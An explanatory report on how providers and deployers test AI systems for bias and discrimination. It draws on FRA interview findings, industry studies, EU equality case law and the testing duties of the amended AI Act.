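# Testing AI systems for bias and discrimination: what providers and deployers do, and what guidance they need

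## What does it mean to test an AI system for discrimination?

Employers, schools, banks, police forces and benefits offices use AI systems to rank, score or select people. A bias test compares how such a system treats different groups. It might check whether the system shortlists women as often as men, or whether it transcribes one ethnic group's speech less accurately than another's. The systems range from chatbots to simple statistical formulas, and the simple ones need testing too. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) warns in *Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that even logistic regression, a decades-old method that turns a few weighted factors into a probability, can contain biases and lead to discrimination.

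The groups that matter most in such a test are those the law protects. They are defined by traits known as protected characteristics, which in the EU are mainly sex, ethnic origin, age, disability, religion and sexual orientation.

### Bias and discrimination

In this field, bias is a systematic difference in a system's outputs or errors between groups. *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues, 2022), published by the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes it from random error, which may distort a single result but balances out on average. Anyone with the right data can measure bias without knowing its cause. If a CV-ranking tool shortlists 30% of male applicants and 20% of female applicants, the gap is ten percentage points.

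Discrimination is a legal concept. It means less favourable treatment, or an unjustified disadvantage, that the law forbids because it is linked to a protected characteristic. No formula can determine whether discrimination has occurred. According to FRA, the companies that build and use AI can assess the risk of a violation, but the courts decide whether one has occurred.

The law recognises two main forms of discrimination. Direct discrimination, which US lawyers call disparate treatment, means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic. A clear example is a CV-ranking tool that deducts points from applicants because they are women. Indirect discrimination, whose closest US equivalent is disparate impact, can arise when a rule looks neutral but puts a protected group at a disadvantage. A tool that ranks down anyone with an employment gap of more than a year applies the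 same rule to men and women, but it will disadvantage more women wherever they take most of the career breaks to raise children.

An employer can defend a rule that causes indirect disadvantage by justifying it. In EU law, the employer must show that the rule serves a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way to reach it. In US employment law, the practice must be job-related and consistent with business necessity. An employer might say that the rule on gaps protects it from hiring people whose skills have gone stale. That is a legitimate aim, but a short skills test would probably serve it better and exclude fewer women, so the defence looks weak. The law allows far fewer justifications for direct discrimination. EU law permits it mainly where the job truly requires the characteristic, with wider exceptions for age.

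A dispute over job advertisements on Facebook shows how a measurement can lead to a legal finding. In experiments that the campaign group Global Witness ran in six countries, Facebook showed advertisements for mechanics mostly to men and advertisements for preschool teachers mostly to women, according to a CNN report carried by KVIA. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, the Dutch equality body, then took up a complaint against Meta, Facebook's owner. Prakken d'Oliveira, the law firm that represented the complainants, explains the Institute's reasoning in *The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights rules that Meta's algorithm engages in…*. The Global Witness research established a presumption of indirect sex discrimination, which shifted the burden of proof to Meta, and Meta failed to refute it. The Institute added that Meta had a duty to monitor how far its algorithm stereotypes people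 and to neutralise the effect, and had not shown that it did so. Meta's lack of convincing tests therefore counted against it. In October 2025 the French rights watchdog also found indirect sex discrimination in Facebook's system. Meta rejected that ruling, according to Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025).

Bias can also occur without discrimination, and vice versa. A measured gap may be lawful because the employer can justify it, and a system may wrong somebody even when a tester finds no gap. Disability is the clearest example. In US law, "screen out" means that a person loses a job opportunity because a disability makes them do badly on an assessment. Schwartz and colleagues warn that comparing group averages may miss this, and that closing the gap between groups will not necessarily prevent it. A video interview tool could give deaf and hearing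 applicants the same average score and still shut out one deaf applicant who needed captions.

### Providers and deployers

The EU AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, gives different roles to the two kinds of organisation that could run a test, providers and deployers. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines a provider as an organisation that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, other than for personal, non-professional purposes. A software company that sells a CV-ranking tool is a provider, and a supermarket chain that ranks applicants with it is a deployer. A public agency that builds a system for its own use is both.

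The provider knows the training data and the design but cannot foresee every way in which customers will use the product, while the deployer knows its applicants and staff but often has little idea how the provider built the system. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) gives the example in *Information Flow* (2024) of an employer that may need to know whether the people in the training data resemble its own applicants. The two groups often differ. For example, a provider may train a tool on a client's current employees, who have already been selected, while the tool has to judge everyone who applies.

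People in the asylum field described two blind spots to FRA. One provider keeps its training data strictly apart from the data the system handles in use, so its developers cannot check whether the information the system picks out correlates with particular characteristics of the applicants. One deployer passes its reports to the security authorities and never learns what happens to them. In the United States, federal agencies reported 1,757 AI systems in 2024 and judged 227 of them likely to affect civil rights or physical safety. Gizmodo's *Federal agencies lack critical information about some of their riskiest AI systems* reports that commercial vendors built more than half of those 227 entirely.

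In the Netherlands, an employer is responsible when its recruitment software discriminates, even if it bought the software from another company, according to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights. The supermarket chain is therefore responsible for discrimination by a tool whose inner workings it may never have seen.

### Where bias enters

Measuring a gap between groups does not by itself show which of several possible causes produced it, and the right remedy depends on the cause.

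Unrepresentative data is a common cause of bias. Models that detect melanoma, a skin cancer, are more accurate on lighter skin because most of the images used to train them show lighter-skinned patients, as Raman, Shen and colleagues (2025) note in *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI*. Collecting more representative data can help in this case.

Collecting more data does not help when the labels record past prejudice, because more records of the same kind will contain the same prejudice. A label is the recorded answer that a model trains to reproduce, such as "hired" or "repaid the loan". *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) describes how a credit model can refuse creditworthy minority applicants because its training data reflect redlining, the old US practice of denying loans to residents of minority neighbourhoods.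 An ordinary accuracy check will not reveal this bias, since it compares the model's outputs with the same prejudiced labels.

Sometimes the labels are accurate but measure the wrong thing. Developers of health software have used the cost of a patient's past care as a stand-in for how ill the patient is. Raman and colleagues list this among the practices that lead models to underdiagnose disease. If hospitals have spent less on one group than on another for the same illness, a model that predicts cost perfectly will rate the first group as healthier than it is.

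Bias also enters through proxies, which are seemingly neutral data closely linked to a protected characteristic. Postcodes can reveal ethnicity, and first names usually reveal sex. Proxies are hard to remove because many of them are also useful for the task. Years of work experience, for example, are partly an indication of an applicant's skill and partly of their age. One employer told FRA that it removes applicants' addresses, which can indicate social class, and uses the distance to the workplace instead. This is probably an improvement, though distance still carries some of the same information wherever rich and poor people live in different parts of a town.

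The last source is how staff use the software's output. They may trust it too much, a tendency known as automation bias. Some asylum authorities use dialect recognition software to check where applicants come from. An expert told FRA that when such a system fails to recognise a dialect, the applicant will be presumed to be lying. Staff may also trust the output unevenly. If recruiters overrule low scores only for applicants from familiar universities, equal scores lead to unequal decisions, which testing the software alone will not reveal.

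### Why deleting the protected characteristic does not remove the bias

Ferrara considers it naive to try to prevent discrimination by deleting sex or ethnicity from the data, because the remaining data still encode the deleted characteristic through proxies. Researchers call this approach "fairness through unawareness".

In an invented example, an employer has records of 1,000 past applicants, all equally qualified, 500 from the ethnic majority and 500 from a minority. Prejudiced recruiters interviewed 50% of the majority applicants and 25% of the minority applicants. The town has two districts. In the north live 400 of the minority applicants and 100 of the majority applicants, and in the south live 100 of the minority applicants and 400 of the majority applicants. The recruiters did not take district into account.

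The employer now deletes ethnicity from the data and trains a model on district alone. In the north, the recruiters interviewed 100 of the 400 minority applicants and 50 of the 100 majority applicants, or 30% overall. In the south, they interviewed 25 of the 100 minority applicants and 200 of the 400 majority applicants, or 45% overall. The model therefore gives every southerner a higher score than every northerner. If the employer uses it to pick the best-scoring half of an identical new pool, everyone from the south will get an interview and nobody from the north will, so the employer will interview 80% of majority applicants and 20% of minority applicants.

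Deleting ethnicity reduced the gap, because with ethnicity in the data the same procedure would have picked all the majority applicants and none of the minority. But the gap is still 60 percentage points, compared with 25 under the prejudiced recruiters. The procedure turned a mild tendency in the records into a hard cut-off and selected applicants entirely by district, which had played no part in the old decisions.

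An expert on recruitment told FRA that one can check for remaining proxies by deleting gender from candidates' profiles and trying to predict it from what is left. If the prediction works, proxies remain; if it fails, the expert regards the data as free of gender bias. The second conclusion goes a little too far, because a better prediction method might have succeeded. A system can also make more errors for one group even when the data doesn't reveal who belongs to it, because the same fact can mean different things in different groups. For example, a career gap may signal low motivation in one group and parental leave in another.

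Equal results do not prove equal treatment either. Ferrara describes a model that favours a group on one feature and penalises it on another, so the two effects cancel out in the group's overall results. The model still applies different rules to members of that group than to everyone else.

Deleting a characteristic from the data also hinders testing, because testers cannot compare groups without a record of who belongs to each. A company in the employment field described this to FRA as a paradox, since proving that you do not discriminate on a characteristic requires data on it. One solution is to withhold the characteristic from the model but make it available, under safeguards, to the people who run the test.

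### The stages of a test

A complete test has six stages: choose the groups, obtain data, measure, judge, correct and retest. The supermarket chain's CV-ranking tool can serve as the example.

The chain first has to decide which groups to compare. Sex and age are the easy choices. Combinations such as women from migrant backgrounds matter too, because a tool can treat women and migrants each fairly on average and still treat migrant women unfairly. The chain also has to choose its categories carefully. Schwartz and colleagues cite research showing that skin type is a poor proxy for ethnicity, because skin types vary widely within one ethnic category and several categories share the same type.

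Next the chain needs the tool's outputs for a large number of applicants, each applicant's group and, if it wants to count errors, some record of who was suitable. This data should not be the data the provider used to train the tool, or the tool will look better than it is. The chain will usually have no records of applicants' ethnicity or religion.

Testers measure bias with a metric, a formula that compares outputs or errors between groups. The simplest metric compares selection rates, the share of each group that gets the favourable outcome. Results for small groups are unreliable. Ferrara shows that standard metrics often flag disparities that are only noise in small groups defined by a combination of characteristics, while fixed thresholds miss real disparities in larger groups.

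Somebody then has to judge whether the gap is too large to be chance, whether it is large enough to matter, and whether the chain can justify it. Statistics can be used to answer only the first question. Courts differ on how much weight the second deserves. US federal appeals courts were split in 2022, according to Schwartz and colleagues, on whether a person who alleges disparate impact must show that a gap has practical as well as statistical significance. The third question calls for lawyers and for people who know what the job requires.

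If the gap is not acceptable, the chain or its provider has to correct it by changing the data, the model, the cut-off score or the instructions to staff. They may conclude that no correction is good enough. In FRA's view, whether the risks can be reduced to an acceptable level should be settled before anyone sells or uses a system.

After any correction, the system needs a new test that covers more than the group that prompted the correction. A provider of recruitment software told FRA that you may well remove bias on one ground without ever knowing how that affected the others. Schwartz and colleagues recommend a thorough assessment before a system goes into use, against limits fixed in advance so that nobody can change them after seeing the results. The chain will also have to repeat the test later, because a tool that passed may fail once the applicants change or the provider updates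 the software.

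## How do providers and deployers look for bias today?

Few organisations appear to complete all six stages of a bias test. In interviews, some people who build or use AI systems describe parts of a test, such as checking the training data or comparing results for men and women, while others describe no test. The main European evidence is FRA's 2025 report, which is based on interviews about AI in high-risk areas. Other researchers have studied AI developers, mostly in companies, and their results only partly agree with FRA's.

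### Whom FRA interviewed

FRA's researchers held 38 interviews between summer 2024 and early 2025, focusing on systems in Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden. Eleven interviewees worked for providers, ten for deployers and five for organisations that both developed and used a system. The other twelve were experts, including academics, staff of human rights bodies and people who had once worked on such systems. The interviews covered asylum, education, employment, law enforcement and public benefits. The systems included tools that rank job applicants, assess how well young children read, and estimate how likely a complaint to the police is to be false. FRA also spoke to 18 members of the public in the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden, six each about education, employment and law enforcement.

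The sample is small, and FRA does not present it as representative. FRA had trouble finding people to interview and suspects that legal uncertainty made some organisations wary. Those that agreed may have been more comfortable with their practices than those that refused, so the study may make practice look better than it is. FRA also promised anonymity and left out details that might identify a system, so outsiders cannot check what the interviewees said. Because the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems did not yet apply, the interviewees were describing what they did voluntarily or under older laws, such as the EU's data protection rules.

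### Awareness has risen more than testing

FRA's earlier interview study, *Getting the Future Right* (2020), found that people who worked with AI knew it could affect privacy and data protection and, to some extent, that it could discriminate. The people FRA interviewed for the 2025 report were more aware of discrimination. However, FRA concludes that this awareness does not necessarily lead to better assessments or better measures against the risks.

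None of the providers or deployers in FRA's 2025 study assessed risks to fundamental rights in a structured way. Fundamental rights are those in the EU's Charter, which include non-discrimination but also the rights to asylum, education and social security. The organisations mostly assessed data protection, technical performance, and legal or business risks. Some tested for bias, but only case by case. One education provider may be an exception. It said that it analysed risks with a structured method that followed both data protection law and the AI Act. FRA does not explain why this did not count. Perhaps the method covered too few rights.

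The 2020 and 2025 studies are only loosely comparable. The earlier study involved 91 interviews, according to *The Safeguarding of Fundamental Rights during the increasing use of AI*, a page by Ecorys, the firm that did the research. FRA's *Artificial intelligence, big data and fundamental rights* explains that the interviews covered fields such as healthcare and retailing. Only two of the five countries, the Netherlands and Spain, appear in both studies. The 2025 study looked for high-risk uses such as recruitment, where, one provider told FRA, scandals over discriminatory systems had already drawn attention to fairness. Part of the rise in awareness may therefore come from the choice of interviewees.

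Research on companies provides better evidence that awareness has risen. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of people who work on AI in industry. For one of these studies, Vaast returned in 2023 to the same 26 practitioners who had given interviews in 2020. They saw a broad shift towards treating AI ethics as an important issue. A change of sample cannot explain this result, although AI ethics covers much more than bias.

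Much of the assessment FRA heard about was informal. A deployer of an asylum tool said one of the "unspoken premises" was that the tool did not compromise applicants' rights. A provider of recruitment software held quarterly meetings to discuss the assumptions behind its test data, and regarded them as risk management, though it did not call them that. Such meetings may well find problems, but they depend on whether colleagues care about the subject. Another provider said it had not developed internal guidelines because customers had not shown enough interest in fundamental rights.

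One deployer in employment went further and measured whether its system was biased by gender and age. This raised awareness in the organisation but led to no new process, measure or policy. FRA does not report the results, so the deployer may have found negligible gaps that needed no correction, or large ones that it left uncorrected. Even if the gaps were negligible, it still needed a plan for repeating the test.

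### What FRA heard in each area

The table shows how many of the 26 interviewees from providers and deployers brought up bias. An interviewee could mention bias without ever having tested for it. Each area had between three and eight interviewees, so one more interview could change the overall pattern.

| Area | Providers and deployers interviewed | How many raised bias |
|---|---|---|
| Asylum | 6 | All six raised bias, data protection or both |
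| Education | 5 | All five |
| Employment | 4 | Their main concern, but FRA gives no count |
| Law enforcement | 3 | One, who said that audits had found none |
| Public benefits | 8 | Five, without prompting |

In asylum, some interviewees assumed that their system could not affect the final decision. A provider of dialect recognition software saw no risk to the right to asylum, but later said that the software's evidence may influence the decision. Another provider, whose system helps to detect security risks in asylum hearings, said that the system could not affect the right to asylum because it plays no part in deciding who receives asylum. Providers that assume this have little reason to test whether errors affect some nationalities more than others. Errors may also stay hidden because applicants cannot report them. Two deployers of a tool that searches for information on countries of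 origin said that applicants do not know about it.

The clearest example of a deployer acting on a suspected bias comes from the education interviews. The deployer realised that a reading tool might underrate children who speak another language at home, because they may not know certain words or references. It asked the provider to adjust the texts and to let schools register pupils who were learning the language as a second language. FRA does not report whether anyone measured the suspected bias before or after the change. One provider had built its own dataset to include more children from underrepresented groups, and said that many companies use existing data because it is cheaper and quicker.

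Other education interviewees were less careful. One deployer described a letter to parents that called the AI's analyses "completely objective". This is hard to reconcile with the risks interviewees themselves described, such as an eye-tracking tool that works less well for children with dyslexia or poor sight. One provider said its system posed no risk to fundamental rights because it did not replace human judgement.

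Interviewees from the employment sector had the most experience of dealing with bias. One had noticed that men more often received recommendations for transport jobs and women for healthcare jobs, which reflects who works in those sectors now. Most testing covers gender, age and nationality, probably in part because employers usually cannot collect data on religion or sexual orientation.

One recruitment provider uses nationality to test for ethnic bias, because CVs often do not state a person's ethnicity. The provider admits that nationality is not a very good proxy but says it is the best it has. The test can easily miss ethnic discrimination, so a good result is only weak evidence that there is none. A Dutch citizen of Moroccan descent counts as Dutch, while a German engineer who has moved to Amsterdam counts as foreign. If the software marked down applicants with Moroccan names, many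 of the people it harmed would be in the Dutch group, and a comparison between Dutch and foreign applicants might show only a small gap.

Law enforcement interviewees seemed the least concerned. The only provider and one of the two deployers knew of no particular risks to fundamental rights. The other deployer uses a system that assesses the risk that prisoners will reoffend, attack other prisoners or harm themselves. An expert told FRA that the system can support decisions on conditional release and temporary leave. The deployer acknowledged the risk of bias but said that two audits had found none. However, an expert said that the system appears to give Roma prisoners systematically higher risk levels. The same expert said that, contrary to expectations, it gave foreign prisoners lower risk levels than nationals.

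The deployer and the expert could both be right. The audits were meant to evaluate the system's efficiency, and they found no bias related to the variables it uses. If ethnicity is not one of those variables, the auditors may never have compared Roma prisoners with others. The system uses facts from prisoners' pasts, and some of these could act as proxies for ethnicity. FRA's report contains neither the audits nor any figures behind the expert's statement, so readers cannot check either claim. Even if Roma prisoners do get higher scores, the system might not be overestimating their risk. To find out, somebody would have to compare its predictions with what the prisoners later did.

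Interviewees also disagreed about the police tool that looks for false complaints. An expert who helped develop it considered the risks very limited, because police officers are also biased when they judge complaints without it. An independent expert said that the tool analyses reports written by police officers, who may introduce bias as they write. If so, the tool can reproduce that bias in every case it handles. This expert and another added that the tool may disadvantage people who speak the language less well, such as tourists and immigrants.

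In public benefits, five of the eight respondents raised bias without prompting. The other three did not, even though systems in this area help officials assess social insurance applications and summarise conversations with applicants. Respondents often raised specific concerns, such as that a transcription tool may be less accurate for a person whose disability affects their voice. A deployer could test for that by transcribing recordings of people with and without speech impairments and comparing the errors, but FRA does not report that anyone did.

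Most of the six jobseekers in the study feared that AI could reinforce existing biases, although some thought it could also reduce them. But people can only report a problem with a system if they know it exists. Of the six parents who discussed reading tools, only one had heard of them. A participant in Spain asked how they could complain about a police system they did not know existed.

### What interviewees call mitigation

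FRA lists measures that interviewees said they take against discrimination, such as using representative data, updating it regularly, keeping separate data for training and testing, and having the deployer's staff select the training data by hand. Some organisations compare the system's outputs with the judgement of a human evaluator. Others test regularly for bias or commission outside audits. More general measures include training staff, flagging doubtful results for manual review and letting staff ignore the system when they think it is unreliable.

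Several of these measures do not reduce bias by themselves. Tests and audits can find a bias, but somebody still has to correct it. Comparing a system's outputs with a human evaluator's judgments only shows whether the two match. If the evaluator marks down children with a regional accent, a reading tool that does the same will pass. Representative data does not help when the labels reflect prejudice.

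To reduce automation bias, some interviewees set a system to produce more false positives, which are cases that it flags wrongly, and tell staff about this. Staff who expect false positives are less likely to accept every result. But people who are wrongly flagged may have to answer questions or wait longer for a decision. If the extra false positives fall mainly on one group, the method creates a new disadvantage for that group. An organisation that uses it would need to compare false positives between groups.

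Interviewees relied heavily on human oversight, in which a person reviews the output or makes the final decision. Some cited it as a reason their system should not count as high-risk. FRA warns that oversight cannot be the only safeguard, because the people overseeing a system may trust it too much or be biased themselves.

For most measures, FRA could not tell why an organisation had chosen them, how well they worked or whether anyone had tested them. In its press release, FRA (2025) calls the approaches fragmented and their effectiveness unproven. Some may work well, but a provider has little evidence for choosing between better data, a different cut-off score and more staff training. An untested measure may also do harm, since correcting one bias can make another worse.

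### What studies of companies add

Research on companies shows how much practice has changed in at least some of them. Holstein and colleagues (2019) interviewed practitioners and surveyed 267 of them. *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos, 2025) summarises the result as a mismatch between academic research, which concentrated on metrics and removing bias from algorithms, and practitioners, who cared more about collecting data and auditing systems when little demographic information is available.

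Many participants in the early studies that Deng and colleagues review had never tested a system for fairness. Those who had were usually reacting to a public incident or acting on their own initiative, and some developers discovered biases "by happenstance". In studies published since 2023, many practitioners report established procedures. Some specialist teams have built dedicated pipelines that run a fixed sequence of tests, and some developers test out of habit. Teams also look for bias earlier, sometimes while still deciding what problem a system should solve. Some developers now use fairness checklists in their everyday work, something earlier studies rarely found.

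This is compatible with FRA's less encouraging finding, because a company can have a fixed procedure for testing bias and still not assess the whole range of fundamental rights. The samples also differ. Deng and colleagues excluded studies that dealt only with public-sector developers, and some of the studies they cite are about specialists in AI fairness, who are likely to work where such procedures exist. FRA's interviewees included public authorities, which may have no such specialists. FRA cites a Dutch pilot project in which some government organisations lacked the expertise to assess how an algorithm affects fundamental rights.

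The two sets of results are closest in finance, human resources and healthcare, where organisations have long had to obey privacy and anti-discrimination laws. Deng and colleagues found that organisations in these fields often formally require fairness testing. But they rarely support the work systematically or give it to people with the necessary expertise, so the testing remains improvised. This suggests that a legal duty may lead organisations to require testing without ensuring that anyone can do it well.

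More than 120 of the 161 studies report that lack of knowledge is a problem even for people whose job includes this work. Free software can now calculate dozens of bias metrics, but its users do not always understand them. In a 2023 study that Deng and colleagues cite, many practitioners applied every metric in a toolkit without knowing what each one meant. They then used the metrics they had picked to argue that a model was fair.

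Boufaied and colleagues found more basic misunderstandings. They interviewed 26 practitioners who had worked in 23 countries. They did not mention fairness when recruiting, to avoid attracting only people interested in it. One participant had never heard of fairness in this sense. Several confused it with accuracy, including one who said a model for COVID-19 data was fair if its accuracy was above 80%.

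A simple calculation shows why this is wrong. Suppose a model gives the right yes-or-no answer for 90% of patients in a majority group but only 50% of patients in a minority group, which is no better than guessing. If the majority group makes up 90% of all patients, the model's overall accuracy is 86%, so it still passes the participant's test.

Formal methods were rare in this study. From the thirteenth participant on, every answer about techniques for promoting fairness fell into the category of no formal technique or protocol. Some of these participants still ran informal checks. One gave a chatbot the same query with Christian and Muslim test cases and considered it fair if the results were equal. Another removed gender and city from the data and concluded that the model had become fairer, although the remaining data can still contain proxies for them. A few participants worked more systematically.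 One team broke its results down by gender, age and region in model cards, short documents describing how a model performs.

*Trust and Transparency in AI* (2025), another interview study in industry, also reports a lack of systematic bias testing and attributes it to shortages of time and resources. Deng and colleagues found the same complaint in many studies. Fairness teams often have to meet deadlines set by the product's developers, which leaves time only for a superficial check. Start-ups find it even harder because they are trying to survive and have no dedicated staff.

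These studies and FRA's interviews make it fairly certain that awareness of bias has grown since about 2020 and that a lack of time and expertise limits testing. It is much less clear how common good testing is. The well-documented examples come mainly from large technology companies, while many of the organisations that use AI to select employees or assess benefit claims are much smaller or are in the public sector.

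### The limits of asking people about their own work

Nearly all of this evidence is what people say about their own work. Of the 161 studies in the review by Deng and colleagues, 106 used interviews, 28 used surveys and 26 used workshops. Only three observed and questioned people in their workplace, and two ran controlled experiments. Interviewees have a reason to make their employer look good. Even an honest answer such as "we regularly test for bias" leaves out which groups the organisation compared, how many people were in each, and how large a gap would have led to a correction.

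Interviewers can also influence the answers. When the participant in the study by Boufaied and colleagues equated fairness with accuracy, the researchers explained the term and gave an example, and the participant's answers improved. This is a sensible way to keep an interview useful, but some of the awareness that such a study records may have begun during the interview. FRA's interviewers also sometimes prompted people about specific rights. The five public benefits respondents who raised bias unprompted are therefore better evidence of awareness than people who agreed that it mattered when asked.

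Interviews can also make practice look worse than it is. *Fairness Hazard Analysis for Socio-Technical Processes* (2026) describes a method for finding points in an organisation's procedures where unfairness could arise. When the researchers tried it in two organisations, one participant remarked that staff already took many mitigating actions, "but we are not aware of this". For example, an employer that has two recruiters read every application may consider this ordinary good practice and never mention it when a researcher asks about bias. Some of FRA's interviewees may have left out safeguards for the same reason.

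The studies' publication dates can also be misleading. *Fairness-in-the-Workflow* (2025) reports on 11 practitioners at seven large technology companies, but the researchers interviewed them in 2022. Because Deng and colleagues group studies by year of publication, the improvement they see from 2023 onwards may have begun earlier. Most of the studies also concern systems that predict or classify, so they provide much less evidence about how organisations test chatbots and other generative AI. Practitioners find these systems harder to assess because the range of possible outputs is so large.

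Researchers can reduce these problems by checking interviews against documents. *Software Fairness Testing in Practice* (2025) studied four AI projects, including one on sign language translation and one on facial recognition, and compared what the interviewees said with test plans and internal papers. A test plan shows at least that somebody decided in advance what to measure. But the participants supplied the documents, so they could have left out a test that went badly. A plan also cannot show whether the test would have detected a real bias. To find that out, a researcher needs access to the system and to data about the people it affects.

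## What does the law require providers and deployers to test?

EU equality law forbids discriminatory decisions whether or not an organisation uses AI to make them, but it does not require anyone to test for bias. The AI Act adds testing duties, mostly for providers, and the main ones begin in December 2027. The United States has no general federal duty to test hiring software for bias, and state and city rules differ widely.

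### EU equality law and the burden of proof

The EU's main equality directives, which date from 2000 to 2006, do not mention AI, but they apply to any decision within their scope. At work, they cover all the main protected characteristics. Outside work, they cover mainly ethnic origin and, in fewer situations, sex. The directives therefore cover a CV-ranking tool that disadvantages disabled applicants but not a tenant-screening tool that does the same. Many national laws fill this gap.

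A rejected applicant can rarely see how the employer's software works, so the directives divide the burden of proof. The applicant first has to show facts from which a court may presume discrimination. Statistics can be enough to meet this requirement, but suspicion alone is not. The employer then has to prove that it did not discriminate.

Suppose a woman shows that the supermarket chain's tool shortlists 30% of men and 20% of women with similar qualifications. If the court accepts this as a sign of discrimination, the chain must prove that the gap has nothing to do with sex, or that it comes from a neutral criterion that the chain can justify. If the chain has kept no records and run no tests, it will struggle to prove either.

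The woman's main difficulty is getting the figures. Global Witness could test Facebook from outside by buying advertisements, but an applicant cannot send thousands of CVs through an employer's private system. Two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice help a little. In *Danfoss* (1989), a Danish employer used pay criteria that its staff could not understand. The Court held that if women earn less on average across a fairly large number of employees, an employer with such an opaque system must prove that it does not discriminate. In *Meister* (2012), the Court held that a rejected applicant has no right to see the employer's file on the person it hired, but that a refusal to disclose any information can count towards a presumption of discrimination. Neither case involved AI, but both suggest that an employer takes a risk when it relies on a tool it cannot explain.

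### When the AI Act's duties begin

The AI Act's testing duties apply to high-risk systems, which fall into two groups. The first group covers sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as selecting job applicants, targeting job advertisements, grading students, deciding on benefits, scoring credit and assessing evidence in asylum cases. The second is AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices and lifts.

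In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed these duties. For the uses in Annex III, they now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI in regulated products, they start on 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027. According to the regulation's preamble, the reason was delays in writing technical standards and setting up national authorities.

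Many systems will be exempt for longer. A provider that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a system before the deadline may keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, as long as it does not significantly change the design. A CV-ranking tool first sold in November 2027 could therefore be sold to new customers in 2029 without having met any of the Act's testing requirements. This rewards providers for releasing a product early and then avoiding significant design changes, even ones that would make it fairer. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

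FRA says it completed its report before the European Commission proposed this amendment on 19 November 2025, and the findings do not directly address the proposal. In the foreword, FRA's director urges providers and deployers to start preparing regardless of possible delays. The postponement does not affect the equality directives, so a deployer can lose a discrimination case in 2026 over a system that the AI Act does not yet require anyone to test.

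### What providers must test

Providers have most of the testing duties. The law firm Osborne Clarke (2026) has compiled the amended AI Act in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*.

Article 9 requires providers to manage risks for as long as the system is in use. They must identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce them, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. They must also test the system before selling it, against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds", so they must decide before testing how large a gap they will tolerate. But the Act does not name a metric or set a maximum gap. Article 9 also covers only risks that a provider can reasonably reduce through the system's design or through technical information, which leaves out much of what deployers do with the system.

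Under Article 10(2)(f), providers must examine their training, validation and testing data for biases that are likely to harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. Under Article 10(2)(g), they must take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate those biases. The Act stresses cases in which a system's outputs influence its future inputs. For example, if software sends more police patrols to one district, officers will record more offences there, and the new records will seem to confirm the software's prediction.

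The data must also suit the people and place the provider intends the system for. A provider that trains a reading tool on data from children in Dublin would have to ask whether the data suit children in rural Spain, if it also intends the tool for them.

A tool can produce biased results even when its provider has checked the training data. For example, a provider may find that women make up half of the data and still sell a tool that ranks them too low. The tests under Article 9 should reveal this, but only if the provider has chosen a metric that compares men with women. The draft European standard on bias could make that choice less arbitrary.

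Under Article 13, the provider must give deployers instructions that state the system's accuracy, its limits and any known circumstances that could endanger fundamental rights. "When appropriate", the instructions must also state how well the system performs for specific groups. This could give deployers some of the information they lack. The supermarket chain, for example, would learn that a tool makes more errors for applicants over 50 before buying it. How much this helps depends on how authorities interpret "when appropriate". A provider would find it hard to argue that group results are inappropriate for a tool that ranks people, but it can't report results it has never measured.

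A provider that has reason to think its system breaches the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, and inform deployers where applicable. This duty covers bias that puts the system in breach, but it does not help if the provider's tests were too weak to find the bias.

### What deployers must do

Deployers have lighter duties than providers. Under Article 26, they must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and assign competent people to oversee it. To the extent that they control the input data, they must ensure it is relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. Employers must also tell affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work, and deployers must inform people when such a system helps to make decisions about them.

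Article 26 does not explicitly require the supermarket chain to compare the tool's results for men and women. But deployers must monitor the system on the basis of its instructions, so the provider can create that duty by including it in them. If the provider instructs customers to compare selection rates every three months, a chain that never does so is probably in breach. If the instructions don't cover monitoring for bias, the duty is much vaguer.

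Some deployers must also carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use a system. Article 27 imposes this duty on public bodies and on private organisations that provide public services, for all the uses in Annex III except critical infrastructure. It also covers any deployer that uses AI to score people's credit or to price life and health insurance. A public job centre that ranks applicants with AI would need an assessment, but a supermarket chain that uses the same tool for its own vacancies would not.

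The assessment must describe how, for how long and how often the deployer will use the system, who is likely to be affected, and what specific harm they may suffer. It must also set out how staff will oversee the system and what the deployer will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain. The deployer sends the results to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act. None of this requires a statistical test, so a benefits office could name bias against migrants as a risk and describe a complaints procedure without measuring whether the bias exists. It could also rely on an assessment the provider has already made, if the cases are similar.

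The 2026 amendment added Article 4a, which allows deployers, under strict conditions, to use sensitive data such as ethnicity to find and correct bias. Under the article, this permission does not oblige them to look for bias.

### Who checks the tests

For most uses in Annex III, including education, employment, benefits, policing, asylum and the courts, Article 43 requires the provider to assess its own compliance, with no outside body involved. The provider may need an outside assessor only for biometric systems, such as facial recognition, and mainly when it has not fully applied a recognised standard. The Commission can extend outside assessment to the other areas.

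FRA thinks self-assessment works only alongside independent bodies with enough money, staff and expertise in fundamental rights. Many of the providers and deployers it interviewed struggled to recognise risks to fundamental rights, and the Act does not require them to publish their assessments in full. Some of the data protection authorities that will supervise AI in policing and asylum already lack the resources for their current work.

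Article 77 lets public bodies that protect fundamental rights, including equality bodies, obtain the documents that the Act requires providers and deployers to keep. If the documents are not enough to establish whether somebody has broken equality law, an equality body can ask the market surveillance authority to organise a technical test of the system. The authority must involve the equality body closely in the test. This could help a rejected applicant who suspects discrimination but has no access to the software.

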